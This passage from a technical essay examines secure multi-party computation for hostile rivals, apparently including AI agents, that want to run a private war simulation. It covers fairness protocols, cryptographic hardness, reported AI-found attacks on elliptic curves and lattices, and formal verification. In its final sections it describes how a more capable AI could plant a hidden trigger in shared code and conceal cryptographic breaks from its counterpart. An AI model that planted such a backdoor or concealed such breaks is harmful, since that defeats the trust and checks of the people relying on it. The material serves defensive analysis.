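If the verdict only decides who gets the territory, the rivals can agree that whoever stops early loses. B then has no reason to stop when it sees that it would lose. But A could jam B's connection and claim that B quit, so the rivals would need a neutral relay to record who stopped sending. The rule also works only if B still accepts it after losing.

Gradual release gives both sides the verdict a little at a time. For example, the rivals could encrypt it with a 128-bit key that neither knows and take turns revealing one bit of the key. If A stops when it is one bit ahead, it can guess the remaining bits, but B can do the same with about twice as many guesses. This is fair only if the rivals have similar computing power. If A's computers are 100 times as fast as B's, A can stop when it needs one more hour of guessing, and B will need 200 hours. A lead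 of a few days could decide a war. *Efficient and Secure Multi-Party Computation with Faulty Majority and Complete Fairness* (2004) avoids Cleve's limit by letting the protocol depend on how long the adversary can compute, which each rival would have to estimate for the other.

Partial fairness allows a small chance that only one side gets the verdict. Moran and colleagues summarise results by Gordon and Katz, who found that over r rounds this chance can be as low as about n/r if one side has n possible inputs, or v/√r if there are v possible verdicts. Ignoring constant factors, keeping the chance to 1 percent takes 40,000 rounds if the verdict only names the winner, or about 67 minutes at 0.1 seconds per round. If the verdict is a percentage and the inputs are 14-bit scores, the rounds take about 46 hours. If the verdict is a percentage but the inputs are whole war plans, n is too large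 for n/r to be useful, and the time rises to almost four months.

This protection does not weaken as the stakes rise, because A's chance of success stays at 1 percent. But the definition of partial fairness lets the whole protocol, including its privacy, fall short of the ideal by 1 percent. The rivals would need a protocol that keeps their inputs secret even when fairness fails.

Another approach is to fine a party that quits after learning the verdict. *How to Use Bitcoin to Design Fair Protocols* (Bentov and Kumaresan, 2014) does this with conditional deposits on the Bitcoin network. An ordinary protocol first splits the verdict into two shares, one held by A and the other by B. A puts down a deposit that B can claim by publishing both shares, and B puts down an equal deposit that A can claim by publishing A's share. A deposit that nobody claims in time returns to its owner. A publishes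 its share and takes B's deposit, which lets B work out the verdict. If B then publishes its own share, it takes A's deposit and neither party has lost money. If B stays silent, A keeps B's deposit but never learns the verdict.

The deposit must be worth more to B than being the only one to know the verdict. Choudhuri and colleagues point out that no practical penalty may be large enough if a party values exclusive knowledge very highly. This is likely in a war for survival, because a state that fears destruction has little use for the money, and one that expects to conquer its rival may expect to get the money back.

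Choudhuri and colleagues instead combine enclaves with a public ledger, such as a blockchain, on which anyone can post a message and nobody can erase one:

1. The rivals' enclaves create a shared secret key. An MPC protocol computes the verdict and gives both rivals a copy encrypted with this key.
2. Each rival has chosen a random number, called a release token, before the computation. Once both have the encrypted verdict, they exchange tokens.
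3. An enclave decrypts the verdict only after its owner proves that both tokens are on the ledger.

A therefore cannot read the verdict without publishing the tokens that B also needs to read it. If A stops before B has received the encrypted verdict, B keeps its token and neither party can decrypt the verdict. The ledger is essential because Cleve's limit applies even to parties with secure processors. Without it, enclaves with reliable clocks can at best ensure that B waits no more than twice as long as A, and A can extend its own wait to hours.

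Because MPC protects the inputs, B's secrets stay safe even if the enclaves fail, but fairness is lost. A has custody of its own enclave and may be able to extract the key with one of the cheap attacks on the memory bus. It could then read the verdict without posting anything to the ledger. A could also cut B off from the ledger at the decisive moment. Witness encryption would replace the enclaves with cryptography alone, but Choudhuri and colleagues considered existing versions too inefficient for practical use.

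A neutral third party is probably the best remedy for rivals fighting for survival, because an honest majority can guarantee delivery however much one side wants to prevent it. If the rivals instead use a single enclave at a neutral site, the guards must also protect the enclave's network connections, because whoever controls the network could let the verdict reach only one side.

### When everyone acts in their own interest

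Cleve's theorem is about a party that wants to cause harm, while Halpern and Teague consider parties who all act in their own interest. Each party wants most to learn the result, and secondarily wants as few others as possible to learn it. Halpern and Teague prove that, under these assumptions, no protocol with a commonly known time limit can compute any function whose value varies.

The argument works backwards from the last round, where a party gains nothing by sending useful information, because no reply can follow and the information might help the others. Everyone can foresee this, so nobody has a reason to send anything in the round before, or in any earlier round. More precisely, Halpern and Teague repeatedly remove every strategy that is never better than some alternative and sometimes worse, until only strategies that reveal nothing useful remain. All the standard MPC protocols they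 examined have a known time limit.

Gordon and colleagues' comparison protocol also has a known last round, but this argument may not apply to it. If a rival stops after reading the verdict, the other side still gets a verdict, so the rival has no incentive to stop.

Halpern and Teague avoid the problem by making the last round unpredictable. Suppose A, B and a third power, C, each hold one share of the verdict, and all three shares are needed to read it.

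1. Each party secretly picks a bit that is 1 with probability α. By exchanging disguised bits, they find out whether the number of 1s is odd, but not who has them.
2. If it is odd, every party with a 1 sends its share to the others.
3. If all three have a 1, everyone learns the verdict. If only one does, its share is useless alone. In that case, or if the number is even, they start again with new shares.
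4. If anyone notices that a share is missing, the honest parties stop for good.

When A is due to send its share, it does not know whether the other two both have a 1 or both have a 0. If both have a 1, A can withhold its share and be the only one to learn the verdict. If both have a 0, they will notice the missing share and A will never learn it. The chance that the trick works is

α² / (α² + (1 − α)²).

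A smaller α makes cheating less attractive, but the protocol takes 5/α³ rounds on average. If learning nothing is worth zero, and each round takes 50 milliseconds, the requirements are:

| Value of learning the verdict alone, compared with everyone learning it | Largest safe α | Average rounds | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.25 | 320 | 16 seconds |
| 100 times | 0.091 | 6,600 | 5.5 minutes |
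| 1,000 times | 0.031 | 173,000 | 2.4 hours |

Very high stakes therefore add only hours, as long as both sides can put an upper limit on the stakes. If a rival places no value on a verdict that its enemy also receives, no α is small enough.

Halpern and Teague prove that this kind of secret sharing cannot work for two parties. Later researchers found other ways to hide the decisive round, including one that works for two. Halpern and Teague's protocol also needs messages to arrive on time, and it secures honest inputs only for functions that pass Shoham and Tennenholtz's test. The choice of α depends on how much each party would gain by being the only one to learn the verdict, and a rival planning to cheat would understate that gain. The others can protect themselves by assuming a much higher gain and choosing a smaller α, since too small an α only makes the protocol slower.

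## Cryptographic assumptions when the parties are powerful AI systems

Most of the cryptographic protocols described so far keep secrets only because certain mathematical problems take too long to solve. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard. Cryptographers believe they are because many capable people have failed to solve them, but this is weaker evidence that a rival who may be much better at mathematics would also fail. In 2026 AI systems found new attacks on several such problems, and the systems' developers are keeping some of the attacks secret.

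### The problems that have to stay hard

A security proof often shows that anyone who could break a scheme efficiently could also solve a particular problem efficiently. How hard that problem is remains an open question (Hurst, 2026, *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*).

Oblivious transfer needs public-key encryption, which in practice often uses elliptic curves. The secret key is a large number s, and the public key is the point reached by adding a fixed point on the curve to itself s times. Shortcuts make this quick to compute. Recovering s from the public key is the discrete logarithm problem, which cryptographers expected to take about 2^128 steps on a 256-bit curve. In the simple oblivious transfer described earlier, B's second public key is a random point, so B can't decrypt the label encrypted with it without solving this problem.

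Homomorphic encryption relies on learning with errors (LWE), the problem of solving many linear equations whose results are all slightly wrong. Most practical schemes use a structured form called Ring-LWE, in which thousands of equations share one list of random numbers. This structure lets the CKKS scheme pack many numbers into one ciphertext, but it may also help an attacker.

| Part of the scheme | What must be hard | Effect of a large quantum computer |
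|---|---|---|
| Oblivious transfer on elliptic curves | Discrete logarithms | Broken |
| Oblivious transfer on lattices | LWE or Ring-LWE | No practical attack known |
| CKKS, and SPDZ's triples | Ring-LWE | No practical attack known |
| Garbled tables and commitments | Breaking a hash function or cipher | Weaker, but longer keys compensate |
| Intel and AMD attestations | Discrete logarithms | Forgeable |

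Peter Shor's 1994 quantum algorithm threatens elliptic-curve cryptography because it can solve discrete logarithms. It can also factor large numbers, which breaks RSA encryption, as AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* describes. Nobody is known to have built a quantum computer large enough to run the algorithm on real keys. The best general quantum attack on hash functions and ciphers reduces a search through 2^128 keys to about 2^64 steps. The rivals could restore the security margin by using 256-bit labels, which would roughly double the size of the garbled tables.

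### Why a recorded session stays dangerous

A rival can save every message and wait for a better attack. In the earlier secret-sharing example, the parties revealed d = 64, which was A's missile firepower minus a random number a, and B's share of a was 45. To help make the triple, A offered B pairs of strings that differed by A's share of a times a place value, and B could decrypt only one string in each pair.

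Suppose both sides followed the protocol correctly, and ten years later B learns to compute discrete logarithms. B decrypts both strings in the pair for the lowest digit, subtracts one from the other and gets 12, which was A's share. B now knows that a was 12 + 45, or 57, and that A's firepower was 57 + 64, which is 20 modulo 101.

A garbled circuit in its basic form fails even faster, because breaking one oblivious transfer gives B both labels on a wire, which reveal the string Δ needed to decrypt every table. If the parties extended 128 initial transfers into millions, breaking the initial transfers exposes B instead, because A can recover B's input bits. With homomorphic encryption, each rival has the other's encrypted inputs and the joint public key, so anyone who solves the underlying lattice problem can read everything. Enclaves have the same weakness if the rivals encrypted their inputs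 with an elliptic-curve key. Deleting the private key after the session doesn't help if A can calculate it from the public key.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) warned on 2 December 2026 that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later, according to the announcement quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026). Rivals in a private simulation could do the same without intercepting anything, because the other side sends them the messages.

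If someone breaks the cryptography later, the damage depends on how long the secret matters. A plan for moving troops may be worthless after a month, while a missile's design could matter for decades. An AI agent that submitted its own weights might need to protect them for as long as it, or any successor resembling it, exists. Signatures and authentication codes only have to hold during the session, because a later break cannot change a verdict the rivals have already accepted.

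### What AI did to cryptography in 2026

Some of the year's best-known results are attacks on RSA keys of 1024 bits or fewer. They do not affect private simulation, because the protocols described here do not need RSA keys that short. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle GPUs to factor an 896-bit RSA number in September. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, then found ways to forge 1024-bit RSA signatures and factor 1024-bit keys with less computation than before. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

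Elliptic curves are a more serious concern. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that each had found flaws in cryptography now used on the internet while testing its unreleased models. The flaws are in the mathematics itself, but they do not affect the new post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, which cover schemes designed to resist quantum computers. The companies have not published their methods or named the affected systems.

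Valsorda (2026) inferred in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought, because three days earlier the NSA had told operators to look for curves other than the larger P-384 and P-521. Hurst is less sure, because the NSA preferred P-384 before these discoveries. Garrett (2026) similarly notes in *What do we do with keys?* that leaving an algorithm off the NSA's list does not in itself mean it is insecure. According to int08h's *Yes, P-256 is probably cooked* (2026), no public paper explains how weak the curves might be.

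Much oblivious transfer software uses 256-bit curves, and rivals should replace it even if they haven't settled this argument. Intel signs its enclave attestations with the 256-bit curve P-256, while AMD uses P-384. If Valsorda is right about P-256, someone might forge an Intel attestation without physical access to a chip.

### A quantum attack on structured lattices

Lattice encryption is the natural replacement for elliptic curves, but a surprising result about it, too, appeared on 30 November. Using unreleased Claude models, Anthropic found a quantum algorithm that solves some versions of Ring-LWE and the related Module-LWE much faster, for very large problems, than cryptographers had thought possible. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded that these problems can no longer count as hard for quantum computers, though he expects the algorithm to be impractical (Aaronson (2026),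 in *Now It Can Be Told*).

In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a panel of 21 cryptographers assessed the quantum attack Anthropic reported. The attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations even against the smallest versions of NIST's two lattice standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Older attacks need vastly fewer. Anthropic found no faster attack for ordinary computers on mainstream lattice schemes. The panel expects the quantum attack to improve but does not know whether it will become practical.

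The panel's figures cover the standards, but improvements to the attack may threaten homomorphic encryption more. For a fixed rank k, the attack's running time is about 2 raised to a multiple of (log n)², where n is the degree. The exponent also grows with k. The standards keep n at 256 and raise k for more security, while CKKS normally has a rank of 1 and raises n, often to 65,536. Going from 256 to 65,536 doubles log n and so only quadruples the exponent. This comparison is an extrapolation and leaves out the size of the numbers and the noise, both of which Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, says can decide whether an attack works.

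The panel also mentions separate attacks on structured lattices. These attacks run on ordinary computers, and their running time grows only slightly more slowly than exponentially. They build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles take to solve.

Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that three of its papers increased confidence in them. If the rivals switched their homomorphic encryption to unstructured lattices, they would lose the packing that makes CKKS efficient, because in the simplest unstructured scheme every encrypted number needs its own list of random numbers. Oblivious transfer would be easier to switch. The rivals need only about 128 slow transfers and can produce the rest with a hash function,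 so they can use a very conservative scheme for those 128.

The panel also recommends combining schemes that rest on different mathematics. For oblivious transfer, A could split each label into two shares and send one through a lattice scheme and the other through a non-lattice scheme. B would have to break both to get a second label. But B makes the same choice in both schemes, so A learns that choice if either scheme fails to hide it.

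### How much warning a rival would get

HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that was a candidate for a NIST standard, had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic reports in *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* that its Claude Mythos Preview model found a hidden symmetry in the scheme after about 60 hours of work, at a cost of roughly $100,000. This reduced the expected work to recover a key of the smallest size from 2^64 steps to 2^38. The attack does not apply to lattice encryption in general. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme, according to Birch (2026) in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes*.

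Doubling the key size would have restored HAWK's strength. Rivals can prepare for attacks like this by choosing much larger keys than they seem to need, but this may not help if someone finds a fundamentally faster method, as Shor did for discrete logarithms.

Hash functions and ciphers look safer than public-key schemes. Mythos Preview also made the best attack on AES weakened to 7 of its 10 rounds 200 to 800 times faster, but the attack still takes about 2^89 operations and an impossible amount of encrypted data. Cryptography Engineering's *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains why this is unsurprising. Designers can make a cipher as messy as they like, while public-key encryption needs a neat mathematical structure with a secret shortcut, and people have found only a handful of those. If ciphers were secure but every public-key scheme had failed, A could still garble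 a circuit, but B would have no known secure way to get the labels for its own input without a third party or special hardware.

The more capable rival may also know about a break that nobody else has found. Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government about their discoveries and then restricted access to them, but a hostile AI system would have no reason to tell anyone. If B is the weaker mathematician, it can base its confidence that a problem is hard only on what its own side and the public have tried, even though its safety depends on what A has tried. B can ask A to prove many things about a simulation, but A cannot prove that it doesn't know a faster algorithm.

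### Security against unlimited computing power

If a majority of the parties are trustworthy, the security of secret sharing does not depend on any computational problem being hard to solve, so even unlimited computing power does not break it. Ben-Or, Goldwasser and Wigderson proved this in 1988, as did Chaum, Crépeau and Damgård independently.

Müller-Quade and Imai (2001) show in *More Robust Multiparty Protocols with Oblivious Transfer* that parties with private channels and a way to broadcast messages to everyone can compute any function securely if no two possible groups of cheaters together include every party. If any single party might be corrupt, three parties meet this condition because any two of them leave out the third, but two parties do not because both are suspects and there is no one else.

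The private channels must not rely on computationally hard problems either. The parties can exchange disks of random numbers beforehand and use each number once to mask a message. In the earlier example of 10,000 runs of 1,000 steps with two multiplications per step, the three-party method needs 20 million multiplications. Each party sends one 8-byte number per multiplication, or 160 megabytes in all. Comparisons would add much more data, but disks are cheap. The random masks that the parties add to their results must also come from disks, not short keys.

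A saved transcript of such a session stays useless to A, however good A becomes at mathematics, unless A gets C's pieces. C could hand them over or have them stolen years later, and it can't easily prove that it has deleted every copy.

Three parties, A, B and C, may also face a problem if A and B accuse each other of refusing to use their private channel. Müller-Quade and Imai note that C can't tell who is lying, so C must either pass on their messages, and so learn their secrets, or let the session end. Adding a fourth party solves this if at most one of the four cheats.

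### Why two rivals cannot have it alone

Suppose each rival enters 1 if it would accept a proposed settlement and 0 if it would not. The two rivals want to learn only whether both would accept, which is the AND of their bits. A rival that enters 0 already knows the result is 0, so it must learn nothing about the other's bit.

Consider one complete conversation T between them. Its probability is the product p × q, where p is the chance that A would send its part in reply to B's messages, and q is the same for B. A's input affects only p and B's affects only q. Perfect secrecy then leads to a contradiction:

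1. When B enters 0, it must not learn A's bit. For any conversation that can happen in that case, p must be the same whether A entered 0 or 1.
2. When A enters 0, it must not learn B's bit, so q must likewise be the same for either of B's inputs.
3. Take a conversation that can happen when both enter 0. Both conditions apply to it, so it is equally likely whatever the rivals entered.
4. The same conversation can therefore happen when both enter 1. A, holding a 1, then can't tell whether B entered 0 or 1, so it does not know the answer.

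Comparing strength scores fails for the same reason, because the comparison can amount to an AND. If each score is 1 or 2, A is stronger only when A has 2 and B has 1. The argument doesn't apply to XOR, because each side can work out the other's bit from the answer and its own bit.

Any protocol that two rivals use to compute a function like AND without outside help must leave at least one of them exposed to someone with unlimited computing power. Protocols based on hard computational problems allow the messages to contain private information, but make it take too long to extract.

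Sending quantum particles instead of ordinary messages does not solve the problem. Hoi-Kwong Lo showed in 1997 that if only B is supposed to learn the verdict, and A learns nothing about B's input, B can cheat and learn the verdict for every possible input. Because A's particles must look the same whatever B enters, B can switch from one input to another by acting only on its own particles. Reading a verdict that is certain does not disturb the particles, so B can read the verdict for one input, then switch to the next. Buhrman, Christandl and Schaffner later proved a similar theorem for protocols that give the verdict to both sides.

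Quantum communication may still make recorded sessions less dangerous. Müller-Quade and Imai describe quantum protocols whose assumptions have to hold only temporarily, so breaking them after the session is too late to help an attacker. The rivals would need a quantum link between them, and at least one hard problem would have to remain unsolved until the session ended.

A neutral dealer could also help in advance. In peacetime, it could give each rival a disk of ready-made oblivious transfers or multiplication triples and then destroy its own copies. Two parties with a perfect oblivious transfer channel can compute any function securely without relying on any problem being hard to solve. The dealer would not need to take part in the simulation or see its messages. But if it secretly kept the triples and gave them to A, A could work out B's inputs from the announced numbers, just as B recovered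 the 20 in the earlier example.

Two rivals with no outsider they both trust must rely on computationally hard problems or special hardware. An enclave also depends on hard problems, because attestation needs signatures that nobody can forge.

### Flaws in the software

Breaking into a computer is usually easier than breaking the mathematics behind a protocol. zkSecurity, a firm that audits cryptographic software, used AI to examine bron-crypto, a library for MPC and shared signing keys, and confirmed four bugs, which the library's developers have fixed. Anthropic's models had already found errors in several major cryptographic libraries. Each rival can write its own version of the protocol software, since the two versions only have to exchange messages in the same format. B then doesn't have to trust A's code, but it still has to find the mistakes in its own code before A does.

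If A breaks into the computer where B keeps its war plan, no protocol can protect the plan. Secret sharing makes this risk worse, because the machine that holds B's input has to exchange thousands of messages with A's machine. Homomorphic encryption needs only a few exchanges, so B could encrypt its input on a computer with no network connection and carry the ciphertexts out on a disk. B would also have to bring the final ciphertext to that computer for partial decryption, and the program that reads the file should be as simple as possible.

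A flaw in the simulator itself is more dangerous, because both rivals run the same simulator and the protocol faithfully reproduces its errors. With the earlier number format, which overflows at 65,536, squaring A's 1,000 units gives only 16,960, and A's strength score drops from 10,000 to 170. If A knows about the flaw, it can leave out nine units and enter 991. The square then becomes 64,577 and the score rises to 646, almost four times what A gets by entering all 1,000.

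One party could also plant a flaw. The simulator might contain a rule that A wins whenever an unimportant input, such as the last digits of a fuel figure, equals a particular 128-bit number. Random testing would almost never find this rule, and a much more capable AI could hide it in code that looks harmless to its rival.

Formal verification, which uses a computer to check a mathematical proof about a program, is the best defence against such flaws. Unlike testing, a proof can cover every input the rivals are allowed to enter. It can show that no number overflows, that adding units never lowers a side's score, and that the circuit computes exactly what the source code specifies. The overflow above would block the proof about adding units, and the hidden rule would block a proof that the winner depends only on the two strength scores.

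Almeida and colleagues (2017) built much of the necessary software in *A Fast and Verified Software Stack for Secure Function Evaluation*. They combined a verified compiler, which turns C programs into circuits, with a verified implementation of Yao's garbled circuits. They reported speeds competitive with unverified software. Their proof covers only semi-honest parties, so hostile rivals would need a similar proof for a protocol that withstands cheating.

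Verification can also help a weaker rival. A might need great skill to write a simulator and prove it correct, but B can check the proof with a small program that it wrote itself. B still has to understand what the proof establishes. Cryptography Engineering warns that such proofs depend heavily on the wording of the theorem, which often takes an expert to check. A could offer a flawless proof of a statement that leaves out a property B needs, so B should write the list of properties itself. No proof of this kind can show that the problems the cryptography relies on are hard, that B's hardware is sound, or that the model predicts real wars.
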